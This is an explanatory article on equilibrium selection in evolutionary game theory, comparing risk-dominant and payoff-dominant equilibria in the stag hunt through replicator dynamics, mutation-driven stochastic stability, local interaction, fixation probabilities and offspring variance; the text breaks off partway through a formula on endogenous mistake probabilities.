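# Risk-dominant and payoff-dominant equilibria in evolutionary dynamics, and when environmental volatility selects cooperation

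## What are risk dominance and payoff dominance, and when do they conflict?

Risk dominance and payoff dominance are two criteria for choosing between the Nash equilibria of a game. A game is any situation in which what each person gets depends on what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which nobody gains by changing their own action alone. Many games have more than one equilibrium. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. The risk-dominant equilibrium is, roughly, the safer one to play when a player has no idea what the other will do. Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) uses both criteria to pick a single equilibrium in every game.

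The two criteria often agree. When they disagree, a group can stay in one equilibrium even though all its members would be better off if they switched to the other together. Biologists and economists want to know which equilibrium a population reaches when successful behaviour spreads by reproduction or imitation, without anyone needing to reason about the game. Payoffs in nature and in markets also vary from year to year, and some researchers think this volatility favours cooperation. Researchers disagree mostly because their models use different games, dynamics and kinds of randomness.

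### The stag hunt

The usual example comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which a hunter who should be keeping his post in a deer hunt runs off after a passing hare. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, put numbers on it. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Anyone who hunts hare gets 3, whatever the other does. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

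| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

In a general symmetric game with two actions, a cooperator gets *a* against another cooperator and *b* against a non-cooperator. A non-cooperator gets *c* against a cooperator and *d* against another non-cooperator. Here *a* = 4, *b* = 0 and *c* = *d* = 3.

A best reply is an action that gives at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the opponent does. *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) defines an equilibrium as strict if each player's action is the only best reply, so anyone who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. Mutual cooperation is strict when *a* > *c*, and mutual safety is strict when *d* > *b*. A stag hunt is a game in which both conditions hold and *a* > *d*. A hunter who abandons a joint stag hunt drops from 4 to 3, and one who goes after the stag while the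 other hunts hare drops from 3 to 0.

Skyrms finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men in a rowboat, who get nowhere unless both row. Skyrms also allows *c* to be slightly larger than *d*, since a hare hunter may do better without competition for the hares.

### The tipping share

Now take a large population whose members meet in random pairs, and let *x* be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns *ax* + *b*(1 − *x*) on average, and a non-cooperator earns *cx* + *d*(1 − *x*). The two are equal at the tipping share

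x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d).

In the hunt above, stag hunters earn 4*x* and hare hunters earn 3, so x* = 3/4. Stag hunters earn more than hare hunters when *x* is above 3/4 and less when it is below.

To get from payoffs to change over time, most models use the replicator equation, in which the share of a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With two strategies this comes to

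dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − non-cooperators' payoff),

which for the hunt is x(1 − x)(4x − 3). Suppose 70% hunt stag. They earn 2.8, hare hunters earn 3, the average is 2.86, and stag hunting shrinks. At 80% the stag hunters earn 3.2 and their share grows.

In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm derives the equation from a simple rule of imitation. Now and then, each person looks at someone picked at random and, if that person is earning more, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. A model of births and deaths in which offspring are proportional to payoff gives the same path at a different speed. In both models, a strategy that nobody uses stays unused.

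The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the population ends up there; *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) has the formal definition. In the stag hunt, stag's basin is everything above 75% stag hunters and hare's is everything below, so hare's basin is three times as large. At exactly 75% the population stays put, but any small push moves it toward one equilibrium or the other.

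### When the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant

If a hunter thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, stag is worth 2 on average and hare is worth 3. Hare is the better reply, so all-hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In general, the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant when *c* + *d* > *a* + *b*.

This is the same condition as a tipping share above one half. Write the tipping share as

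x* = (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

Both bracketed terms are positive in a stag hunt, so the fraction exceeds one half exactly when *d* − *b* > *a* − *c*, which rearranges to *c* + *d* > *a* + *b*.

Harsanyi and Selten originally defined the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. In a symmetric game, the products are (*a* − *c*)² for cooperation and (*d* − *b*)² for safety. Both losses are positive, so comparing their squares is the same as comparing the losses, which gives the condition just derived. For the hunt, the products are 1 and 9.

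If the stag payoffs stay at 4 and 0 and the hare is worth *h*, the two criteria conflict when *h* is between 2 and 4, as with our hare at 3. All-stag is payoff-dominant for any *h* below 4, and all-hare is risk-dominant for any *h* above 2. With a hare worth 1, the tipping share falls to 1/4 and both criteria favour the stag. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives the same rule with the stag scaled to 1, so the safe action is risk-dominant when it pays more than one half.

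The two criteria can favour different equilibria. Risk dominance compares what a player gets from each action while the other's action stays fixed (4 against 3, and 0 against 3), whereas payoff dominance compares both players hunting stag with both hunting hare. Suppose players now receive an extra 2 whenever their partner hunts hare, whatever they hunt themselves. Stag then yields 4 against stag and 2 against hare, while hare yields 3 and 5. Players can't affect the extra 2 by their own choice, so the best replies are unchanged, the tipping share is still 3/4, and the replicator equation moves the population exactly as before. But all-hare now gives everyone 5, which makes it the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, then, a population does not move towards an equilibrium just because it is better for everyone.

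Van Damme explains that Harsanyi and Selten's axioms for risk dominance require the same answer for any two games with the same best replies. Payoff dominance violates that requirement, but Harsanyi and Selten still ranked it first because they held that rational players can count on each other to see what is good for both. Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing, and he cites an objection by the game theorist Robert Aumann. In van Damme's version of the hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other player hunts stag and 2 otherwise. Even a player who intends to hunt hare would therefore like the other to hunt stag, so a promise to hunt stag is uninformative. The objection has less force with the payoffs used here, where a hare hunter gets 3 either way and has no reason to lie. Van Damme and Carlsson test intuition with a bet in which a player wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts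 a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting is worthwhile only for someone at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept, and they suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over. In 1995 Harsanyi gave up the ranking and used risk dominance instead.

Risk dominance has no single agreed meaning when there are more than two players. Suppose three hunters must all take part to catch a stag worth 1 to each, and a hare is worth 0.35. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure selects the stag, because (1 − 0.35)² is about 0.42, which exceeds 0.35. Van Damme and Carlsson's method, in which players observe the hare's value with a small error, selects the hare, because 0.35 exceeds one third.

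The other limit is that risk dominance depends only on the payoffs, while a basin of attraction also depends on how people adjust. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, study a variant of the replicator equation that scores each action by the logarithms of the opponent's probabilities instead of by expected payoff. For two players who start from the same mix, the paper's formula puts the boundary in our stag hunt where x = (1 − x)³, at about 0.32 instead of 0.75. Stag then has the larger basin, even though hare is still risk-dominant.

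### The prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, yet both would gain if both cooperated. The standard payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator (*T*, for temptation), 3 for mutual cooperation (*R*, reward), 1 for mutual defection (*P*, punishment) and 0 for cooperating against a defector (*S*, sucker):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
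|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

A player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against another defector. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the first incentive greed and the second fear. A stag hunt has fear but no greed, since no player wants to defect against a partner who is sure to cooperate.

With these numbers, the formula for the tipping share gives −1, which no population can have. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is negative for every mixed population, so the share of cooperators always falls when both types are present. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so the two criteria cannot conflict. Mutual cooperation pays both players more, but it isn't an equilibrium, so calling it the payoff-dominant equilibrium here is a mistake, though a common one.

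Better luck or a better starting point can rescue cooperation in a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the game or the rule by which people respond to it has to change. The best-known change is repeated play, which Skyrms shows can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues get cooperation from the same payoffs in the table, but only with their logarithmic score, under which a dominant action always declines.

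### Three kinds of randomness

The replicator equation is deterministic, so a population near all-hare can never leave. Models add randomness in three ways, with quite different effects.

*Mutation* is a random change of strategy by an individual, through error, experiment or the arrival of a newcomer. Mutations occur independently, so in a large population their number varies little relative to the population's size. If each of 10,000 stag hunters has a 1% chance of hunting hare by mistake, about 100 will do so on a given day, give or take 10. A large shift would require many people to mutate at once, which is very unlikely. But mutation can reintroduce a strategy that has vanished, and over a very long time mutations tend to move a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

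*Chance in births and deaths*, or demographic noise, exists even if nobody makes a mistake. In a small group, a few stag hunters may die childless through bad luck. This effect too fades as the population grows. Sandholm sets out the underlying theorem that a large enough population almost certainly stays close to the path of the deterministic equation over any fixed stretch of time. The theorem does not extend to unlimited time. Unlike mutation, demographic noise cannot bring back a lost strategy, so without mutation a finite population eventually becomes all one type and stays that way.

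An *aggregate shock* is a random change in payoffs that hits everyone playing a strategy at the same time. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, build their model on such shocks and contrast them with demographic noise and errors in observing payoffs, which affect individuals separately. A bad year for deer hurts all stag hunters at once, so a larger population doesn't reduce the effect. An aggregate shock moves the tipping share itself, whereas a mutation pushes the population towards or across a fixed one. If a shared stag is worth 5 in a good year, the tipping share is 60%; if it is worth 3.5 in a poor year, the tipping share is about 86%. A population with 80% stag hunters therefore gains more of them in a good year and loses some in a poor one. In Wang and colleagues' model, a shock that shifts all four payoffs equally has no effect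 on which strategy spreads, because it doesn't change the difference between the strategies' payoffs.

### Volatility and harshness

Volatility means the variance of payoffs over time with the average held fixed. Harshness means a lower average payoff or a lower chance of survival. Psychologists who study childhood adversity make much the same distinction. *Childhood environmental harshness and unpredictability negatively predict eHealth literacy* defines harshness as the average level of outside threats, such as violence and disease, and unpredictability as the variation around that level.

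It is easy to change volatility and the average payoff at the same time. Suppose the stag hunt fails completely in one year out of four and pays 4 to each of the two hunters in the others. Payoffs are now volatile, but the average has also dropped to 3, the same as hare, so on average the game is no longer a stag hunt. If stag hunting then dies out, the lower average may be the whole reason. To isolate volatility, a modeller would have to raise the payoff in good years to about 5.33, which brings the average back to 4. Harshness need not favour either action, since subtracting 1 from every payoff in the original hunt, or halving them all, leaves the tipping share at 3/4.

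Harshness and uncertainty can also be linked in the real world, not only confused in a model. Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007), in *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, argue that individuals in a harsher environment perceive their resources as less predictable, and that this perceived uncertainty raises cooperation. If they are right, a field study that finds more cooperation in harsh places cannot by itself show whether the cause is the low average level of resources or their variance.

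## Why do random errors usually carry a population to the risk-dominant equilibrium?

Under the replicator equation, a population that starts in hare's basin of attraction ends up all-hare and stays there. But if enough hunters go after the stag by mistake on the same day, the population crosses the tipping share and everyone else follows. Mistakes can also carry it back, so over a long enough time the population moves between the two equilibria. It spends most of its time in the one that takes more mistakes to leave, which in a symmetric two-action game is normally the risk-dominant one.

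### Counting mutations

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) modeled this idea in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*. A finite number of players choose between two actions in each period, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Because of inertia, only some players reconsider their action in any given period. Those who reconsider choose a myopic best reply, which is the best response to what the others are doing now, without trying to predict what they will do next. Each player mutates independently with a small probability ε per period.

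Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains how mutations affect long-run behavior under these assumptions. Without mutations, everyone eventually settles on the same action, and the starting point largely determines which one. With mutations, the population can get from any state to any other, and a standard theorem guarantees a unique long-run distribution, which gives the share of time the population spends in each state regardless of where it began. As ε goes to zero, the distribution concentrates on one of the two equilibria, or on both if there is a tie. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share of time remains positive in this limit.

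(In the original model, players switch to whichever action is earning more on average, which is closer to imitation than to best reply. Weidenholzer uses a true best reply, which changes the thresholds by about one player and leaves the results much the same.)

Kandori and colleagues illustrate the model with a dormitory of ten students, each of whom owns one of two kinds of computer. Two students with the same kind can work together, which is worth 2 to each if they have the better machine and 1 if they have the worse one. Students with different machines get nothing from each other. The tipping share is one third, so the better machine spreads if at least four students have it and dies out if three or fewer do. A mutation could be a student who moves out and is replaced by a newcomer with the other machine. It takes four mutations to tip a dormitory where everyone has the worse machine,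 and seven to tip one where everyone has the better machine.

Seven simultaneous mutations are far less likely than four. If each student mutates with a probability of 1% per period, four or more of the ten will mutate in the same period about once in 500,000 periods, and seven or more about once in 860 billion.

So the better machine is selected in the long run. But we can't tell from this example which criterion determines the outcome, because the better machine is also risk-dominant (2 + 0 is more than 0 + 1). Kandori and colleagues show that the payoff-dominant equilibrium is always selected when the two actions have the same worst payoff, which is 0 in the dormitory. In that case *b* = *c*, and the condition for cooperation to be risk-dominant, *a* + *b* > *c* + *d*, reduces to *a* > *d*. In the stag hunt, the worst payoffs are 0 for stag and 3 for hare, and the two criteria select different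 equilibria.

In a stag hunt with 100 players, a hare hunter who reconsiders will switch to stag only if at least 75 of the other 99 hunt stag (74 would give an average payoff of 2.99, and 75 gives 3.03). Leaving the all-hare state therefore takes 75 mutations. Leaving the all-stag state takes only 25, because each remaining stag hunter then sees 74 others hunting stag and does better with hare. With exactly 75 stag hunters, the population can go either way, depending on who reconsiders first.

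The next table shows the chance that this many players mutate in a single period:

| Mutation rate | 25 or more of 100 stag hunters mutate | 75 or more of 100 hare hunters mutate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| 5% | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| 1% | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹²⁷ |

Leaving all-stag and leaving all-hare both become rarer as the mutation rate falls, but leaving all-hare becomes rarer much faster. At a rate of 10%, leaving all-stag is about 10⁴⁸ times as likely as leaving all-hare, and at 1% it is about 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. In the limit as the mutation rate goes to zero, the population spends all of its time hunting hare. Mutations can also build up over several periods, since inertia stops some mutants from switching straight back. Both transitions are therefore easier than the table indicates, but leaving all-stag still takes 25 mutations and leaving all-hare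 takes 75.

In a large population, a share x* of the players must mutate to leave the safe equilibrium, and a share 1 − x* to leave the cooperative one. Cooperation is harder to leave when x* is below one half, which is exactly when it is risk-dominant. The fact that all-stag gives everyone a higher payoff than all-hare makes no difference, as under the replicator equation.

### Does the kind of mistake matter?

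The count above treats all mistakes as equally likely, but people probably make a mistake less often when they lose more by it. A hare hunter who tries for the stag alone loses 3, while a stag hunter who abandons a successful hunt loses only 1.

Sandholm (2010), in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability*, allows for this by studying a broad class of rules in which players usually choose a best reply but sometimes make a mistake. He assigns each mistake a number that measures how quickly it becomes unlikely as the noise shrinks. The sum of these numbers over the mistakes needed to reach the tipping share measures how hard it is to leave an equilibrium.

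With equally likely mistakes, this gives 3/4 for leaving all-hare and 1/4 for leaving all-stag, a ratio of 3 to 1. Under logit choice, the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff it gives up, so each mistake counts in proportion to that payoff. At a share *x* of stag hunters, hunting stag instead of hare gives up 3 − 4*x*. Adding this up from *x* = 0 to *x* = 3/4 gives 9/8 for leaving all-hare, and the corresponding sum for leaving all-stag is 1/8. The ratio is 9 to 1, the same as the ratio of Harsanyi and Selten's products of losses. Under probit choice, where players see the payoffs with normally distributed noise, each mistake counts in proportion to the square of the payoff lost, and the ratio is 27 to 1.

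All three rules select hare. Sandholm proves that when players meet in random pairs, every rule in his class selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. The rules can disagree when payoffs are not a linear function of the population's shares, as with traffic congestion. The result can also fail if the probability of a given mistake depends on the population's current state.

The long-run prediction involves two limits, in which the mutation rate goes to zero and the population grows without bound. Sandholm also shows that the order in which these limits are taken doesn't change the prediction for noisy best replies, but sometimes does for imitation with mutations.

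### Foster and Young, and Young's conventions

Foster and Young (1990) introduced the concept of stochastic stability, slightly before the dormitory example, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a title Sandholm later used too. Biologists at the time relied on the evolutionarily stable strategy, which rare mutants cannot invade once nearly everyone uses it. In the stag hunt both stag and hare pass this test, and under the replicator equation both all-stag and all-hare attract any population that starts close enough. Foster and Young pointed out that neither property guarantees long-run stability when random disturbances never stop. They defined a set of states that remains stable under small but continual disturbances, and showed how to compute it. Imhof (2005) thinks their paper was the first to present a continuous-time replicator model with random effects.

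Young's own version, published in 1993, is about conventions between people in different roles, such as buyers and sellers. As Weidenholzer describes it, each role has its own population, and in each period one person from each is drawn to play. Each player sees only a random sample of *r* plays from the last *m* and chooses a best reply to it, apart from the occasional mistake. In two-action coordination games, the players settle on a convention, and in the long run it is the risk-dominant one.

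Incomplete samples matter in this model because players who both saw the whole record could miscoordinate forever, each switching to the action the other had just abandoned. Random samples let them see different parts of the record and coordinate by chance. Much of the later literature assumed that players must sample at most half of the record. Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, prove that in two-action coordination games any incomplete sample is enough, and that its size does not affect which convention is most likely in the long run.

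### How long the change takes

The table above also points to the main objection to these models, which is how long the switch can take. With a mutation rate of 1%, a population of 100 stag hunters would have to wait about 10²⁷ periods for 25 of them to mutate at once. At one period per second, that is around two billion times the age of the universe. For 1,000 hunters, the number of mutations needed rises to 250. The expected wait grows like 1/ε raised to the number of mutations needed, and therefore exponentially with the size of the population.

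Kandori and colleagues recognized this problem and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard, an example Weidenholzer repeats. Many people consider QWERTY inefficient, but it has so many users that independent decisions to try something else will not displace it in any reasonable time. In a large population, then, the long-run prediction can be correct and still be no guide to the next thousand years, because the population stays in whichever equilibrium its history led to.

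Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, agreed that history decides the outcome in large populations where everyone meets everyone, but argued that this changes when people interact mostly with a few neighbours. He put the players on a circle, where each plays only with the *k* nearest players on either side.

Suppose everyone on the circle hunts stag, each player has one neighbour on each side, and one player mutates to hare. Each of the mutant's neighbours now has one stag-hunting neighbour and one hare-hunting neighbour. Hare is the better reply to an even split, so they switch when they next reconsider. The mutant might reconsider first and go back to stag, since both neighbours still hunt it. But once two adjacent players hunt hare, each has a hare-hunting neighbour and neither wants to switch back. The stag hunters next to this block then switch too, and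 the block grows until it covers the circle.

A single mutation can therefore start the move from stag to hare, whether the circle has 100 players or a million. Hare takes longer to spread around a larger circle, but needs no more mutations. With *k* neighbours on each side, *k* adjacent mutants are enough to start the move, and the expected wait grows like 1/ε raised to the power *k*.

Stag cannot spread in the same way. A hare hunter at the edge of a block of stag hunters also has one neighbour of each kind, and prefers to keep hunting hare. The population leaves all-hare only if mutations break up every pair of adjacent hare hunters, which takes at least 50 mutations on a circle of 100. Local interaction thus makes the risk-dominant equilibrium quicker to reach, and greatly increases the number of mutations needed to leave it relative to the number needed to reach it.

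Local interaction also helps with an objection that Weidenholzer attributes to Kim and Wong, who showed that adding a single bad action to a game can reverse the prediction. If the safe action pays 3 against itself and 2 against the cooperative one, while the cooperative action pays 4 against itself and 0 against the safe one, the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant. The added action is always worse for the player who chooses it, and it also does great damage to anyone playing safe and half as much to anyone cooperating. If the damage is large enough, one player who chooses this action by mistake makes cooperation the best reply for everybody else, so one mutation is enough to leave the safe equilibrium. On a circle, the mistake affects only the two players next to the one who made it. They may start to cooperate for a while, but the safe action soon spreads back from the rest of the circle.

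### Radius and coradius

*Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* (Ellison, 2000) later gave a general method for comparing equilibria by counting mutations. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mutations that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the number of mutations needed to reach the equilibrium from the state that requires the most. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is the stochastically stable one.

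For all-hare in the hunt with 100 players, the radius is 75 and the coradius is 25. On the circle with one neighbour on each side, the radius is at least 50 and the coradius is 1.

The coradius also limits how long the population has to wait to reach an equilibrium, but it can overstate the wait. Ellison's example is the evolution of a mouse into a bat. Suppose this takes two mutations, and the first produces a mouse with a flap of skin. If such a mouse cannot survive, both mutations have to happen together, and at a mutation rate of 1% the wait is about 10,000 periods. If it can survive, the wait is about 200 periods, 100 for each mutation. Ellison's modified coradius therefore subtracts a correction for every stable resting place along the way. A population reaches an equilibrium sooner if it can approach it in small steps, and that equilibrium may be stochastically stable even when the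 unmodified coradius does not show it.

### Chance in births and deaths

For finite populations, biologists usually ask instead how likely a single mutant's descendants are to eventually take over a population that is otherwise all of one type. This likelihood is the mutant's fixation probability.

The standard model is the Moran process. In each step, one individual has one offspring, which replaces a randomly chosen member of the population, so the total stays at *N*. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, fitness is a baseline of 1 plus *w* times the payoff from the game, where *w* is the strength of selection. When *w* is close to zero, selection is weak and the game has little effect on who reproduces.

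Let T⁺ᵢ be the probability that the number of mutants goes from *i* to *i* + 1 in one step, and T⁻ᵢ the probability that it goes to *i* − 1. The fixation probability of a single mutant, as given in *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models of the survival of cooperation in cancer* (2022), is

φ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ T⁻ᵢ/T⁺ᵢ),

where *k* runs from 1 to *N* − 1 and *i* from 1 to *k*. If the game has no effect on fitness, every ratio is 1 and φ = 1/*N*. One of the *N* individuals will eventually be the ancestor of everybody, and each has the same chance.

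*Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) distinguishes two tests of whether selection favours a strategy. In the first, a single mutant must have a better than 1/*N* chance of taking over a population of size *N*. In the second, its chance must exceed that of a single mutant of the rival type when the roles are reversed. Under weak selection in a large population, a cooperator in a stag hunt passes the first test if the tipping share is below one third (the one-third law) and the second if that share is below one half, which is the condition for risk dominance.

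The values 1/3 and 1/2 both come from averaging a mutant's payoff advantage over the shares *x* that its lineage passes through on its way from near 0 to fixation at 1. Expanding the formula for small *w* shows that each share is weighted by 1 − *x*. Low shares count for more because every lineage starts there and most die out before reaching the high ones. With these weights, the average value of *x* is 1/3. Since the payoff advantage is linear in *x*, its average equals its value at *x* = 1/3, so the mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/*N* if its strategy is the better one when a third of the population uses it. When the two fixation probabilities are compared with each other, the weights are equal, so the average share is 1/2.

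In our hunt, a lone stag hunter fails both tests because the tipping share is 3/4. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters passes both because hunting hare has the higher payoff as soon as a quarter of the population does it. With 100 players and *w* = 0.001, the probability of taking over is about 1.02% for the hare hunter's lineage and about 0.92% for the stag hunter's, compared with 1% by chance.

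The two tests can also disagree. If the hare is worth 1.6 instead of 3, the tipping share is 40% and stag is risk-dominant. A single stag hunter is then more likely to take over than a single hare hunter, but both chances are below 1/*N*. With the stag payoffs fixed at 4 and 0, the two strategies resist each other's invasion in this way whenever the hare is worth between 4/3 and 8/3.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in a review also called *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note that under weak selection, the strategy with the higher fixation probability is the one with the larger basin of attraction in the deterministic model. But this selection is much weaker than what Kandori and colleagues found. If rare mutations occur equally often in both states, then with the figures above, the population would be all-hare only about 52.5% of the time.

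Stronger selection increases the risk-dominant strategy's advantage. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* uses an imitation rule in which people are more likely to copy those who earn more. Under this rule, the risk-dominant strategy has the higher fixation probability in a large population at any strength of selection. In the stag hunt with 100 players and a selection strength of 0.1, a lone hare hunter is about 24,000 times as likely to take over as a lone stag hunter.

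The one-third law is less robust. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) lists the many models of reproduction in which researchers have proved it, but all of them assume weak selection and a population of constant size. As selection becomes strong, the test for invasion in a finite population becomes the ordinary one for an infinite population, and a single mutant of either type does worse than chance. *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) reports simulations of growing populations in which stronger selection helps a mutant even though the tipping share is one third or more. The law also depends on how payoffs translate into offspring, and *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) identifies cases in which it is reversed.

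Chance can also enter through the games themselves. So far, each player's fitness has reflected their average payoff against the whole population, as if everyone played many games before anyone reproduced. Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca (2005), in *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*, simulated a stag hunt in which only a few games take place between one birth and the next. Stag pays 6 against stag and 0 against hare, and hare pays 5 and 1. The tipping share is exactly one half, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant in the sense used here. (The paper calls hare risk-dominant because its worst payoff is higher.)

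With many games per birth, the population went to whichever action started with a majority. With one game per birth and 1,000 players, it went to hare from every starting point, because only the two players who had just met had a payoff and could reproduce. If both hunt stag, a stag hunter reproduces, and if both hunt hare, a hare hunter does. If they differ, the stag hunter earns nothing and the hare hunter reproduces. When stag hunters make up a share *x* of the population, a stag hunter is therefore born with probability *x*² and dies with probability *x*. Since *x*² is smaller than *x* in any mixed population, the share of stag hunters tends to fall. Stag hunters who meet each other earn six times as much as hare hunters who meet each other, but this makes no difference here because successful stag hunters never compete directly with hare hunters to reproduce.

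### When the number of offspring varies widely

In all of these models, selection works through the average number of offspring. In *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2022) show that the variance in offspring number can matter more than the average, and even reverse the direction of selection.

The model uses a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up a payoff *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. Defectors always get a higher payoff than cooperators. Births and deaths are separate events, so the population size fluctuates, but crowding raises the death rate and keeps the total near a carrying capacity *M*. A higher payoff increases the expected number of offspring, and it increases the variance in that number by δ₂ times as much. In the usual model of births, where offspring arrive one at a time, δ₂ is 1.

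When selection is weak, the expected change in the share *p* of cooperators is proportional to

*c* *p*(1 − *p*)(δ₂/*M* − 1).

The −1 is the ordinary disadvantage of cooperating, and δ₂/*M* is the effect of the variance. Cooperators have the advantage when δ₂ is larger than *M*.

Suppose a small population has 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, and the number of defectors rises or falls by 10 with equal probability. If it rises to 60, the share of cooperators drops to 45.5%. If it falls to 40, their share rises to 55.6%. Their average share is then 50.5%, a slight gain, even though the average number of defectors hasn't changed. The gain remains when the population returns to its carrying capacity, because both types grow or shrink in the same proportion. Fluctuations in the number of cooperators help defectors in the same way, but defectors have higher payoffs and therefore fluctuate more,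 so cooperators gain on balance.

The condition is hard to meet. In a population of 100, an increase in payoff has to raise the variance in offspring more than 100 times as much as it raises the mean. Wang and colleagues simulated populations in which this happens because individuals with higher payoffs breed less often but have larger litters. They suggest that such variance is realistic for open-sea animals, a few of which leave enormous numbers of offspring while most leave none. Even when the condition is met, the effect can be small. In one of their examples, where the carrying capacity is 100, δ₂ is 140, and half of the population cooperates at the start, their formula gives cooperators a 50.07% chance of taking over. The condition is easier to meet in a population that starts small and grows slowly, because δ₂ then only has to exceed the initial number of individuals.

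When variance is large enough that δ₂ exceeds *M*, a stag hunt behaves like a game with the sign of every payoff reversed, so stable states become unstable and unstable ones become stable. In our hunt, the population would leave both all-stag and all-hare and fluctuate around the old tipping share, with about 75% hunting stag. That is far more stag hunting than the mutation models predict, but neither equilibrium has been selected, because both types persist for a long time. If the variance that does not depend on payoffs is also very large, chance overwhelms this pull towards the middle and the population spends most of its time near one extreme or the other.

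This effect fades as the population grows, like other demographic noise and unlike an aggregate shock. With a carrying capacity of a million, δ₂ would have to exceed a million.

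## When does evolution select the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead?

If mutations are about equally rare in both equilibria, evolution favours the risk-dominant equilibrium because more mutations are needed to leave it. But if people experiment less when they are doing well, the payoff-dominant equilibrium can outlast the risk-dominant one, even though fewer mutations are enough to end it. Other models select the payoff-dominant equilibrium by changing assumptions about how people meet, whom they copy or where they live.

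### Rarer mutations in the better equilibrium

*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) uses a game in which two players get 8 each if both choose action 1 and 6 each if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the player on action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. Everyone is better off at all-1, but action 1 is the better choice only when more than 60% of players choose it, so all-2 is risk-dominant. In a large population of *N* players, it takes about 0.4*N* mutations to leave all-1 and 0.6*N* to leave all-2. With a constant mutation rate, the population therefore eventually spends nearly all of its time at all-2.

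Economists often interpret mutations as experiments, which makes a constant mutation rate odd. Players at all-1 already earn the highest payoff in the game and have little reason to experiment, while players at all-2 might experiment in the hope of earning more. So Bergin and Lipman set the mutation rate at ε on all-2's side of the tipping share and at ε^α on all-1's side. The chance of leaving all-2 is then on the order of ε^(0.6*N*), and the chance of leaving all-1 is on the order of ε^(0.4α*N*). If α is above 3/2, all-1 is harder to leave, and the share of time the population spends there approaches one as ε goes to zero.

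In the stag hunt with 100 players and a hare worth 3, the exponent must exceed 3 because it takes 75 mutations to leave all-hare and only 25 to leave all-stag. If hare hunters mutate once in a hundred periods, stag hunters must mutate less than once in a million.

Making one mutation rate a fixed fraction of the other does not change the long-run prediction. Suppose stag hunters always mutate 100,000 times less often than hare hunters. When hare hunters mutate at a rate of 1%, stag hunters mutate at a rate of one in ten million, and all-stag lasts longer. If the hare hunters' rate falls to 0.01%, the stag hunters' rate falls to one in a billion, but it would have to be below one in a trillion for all-stag to last longer. All-hare therefore lasts longer, and its advantage keeps growing as the rates fall further.

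The paper's general theorem covers almost any way of adding mutations to a finite population. For any long-run distribution that is possible without mutations, such as an even split between all-stag and all-hare, some mutation rates, as small as one likes, bring the population's long-run behaviour as close to that distribution as one likes. Small mutation rates alone therefore don't determine which equilibrium is selected. The selection in the models of Kandori and colleagues and of Young depends on the assumption that all mutation rates go to zero at the same speed. Bergin and Lipman argue that nobody can judge whether this assumption is right without a model of why mutations happen.

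### Where mistakes come from

van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, supply such a model. Players can make mistakes rarer by taking more care, but care is costly, and eliminating mistakes altogether is infinitely costly. They take more care when a mistake would cost them more. With one of the cost functions in the paper, a player chooses a mistake rate of

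δ / (δ + L),

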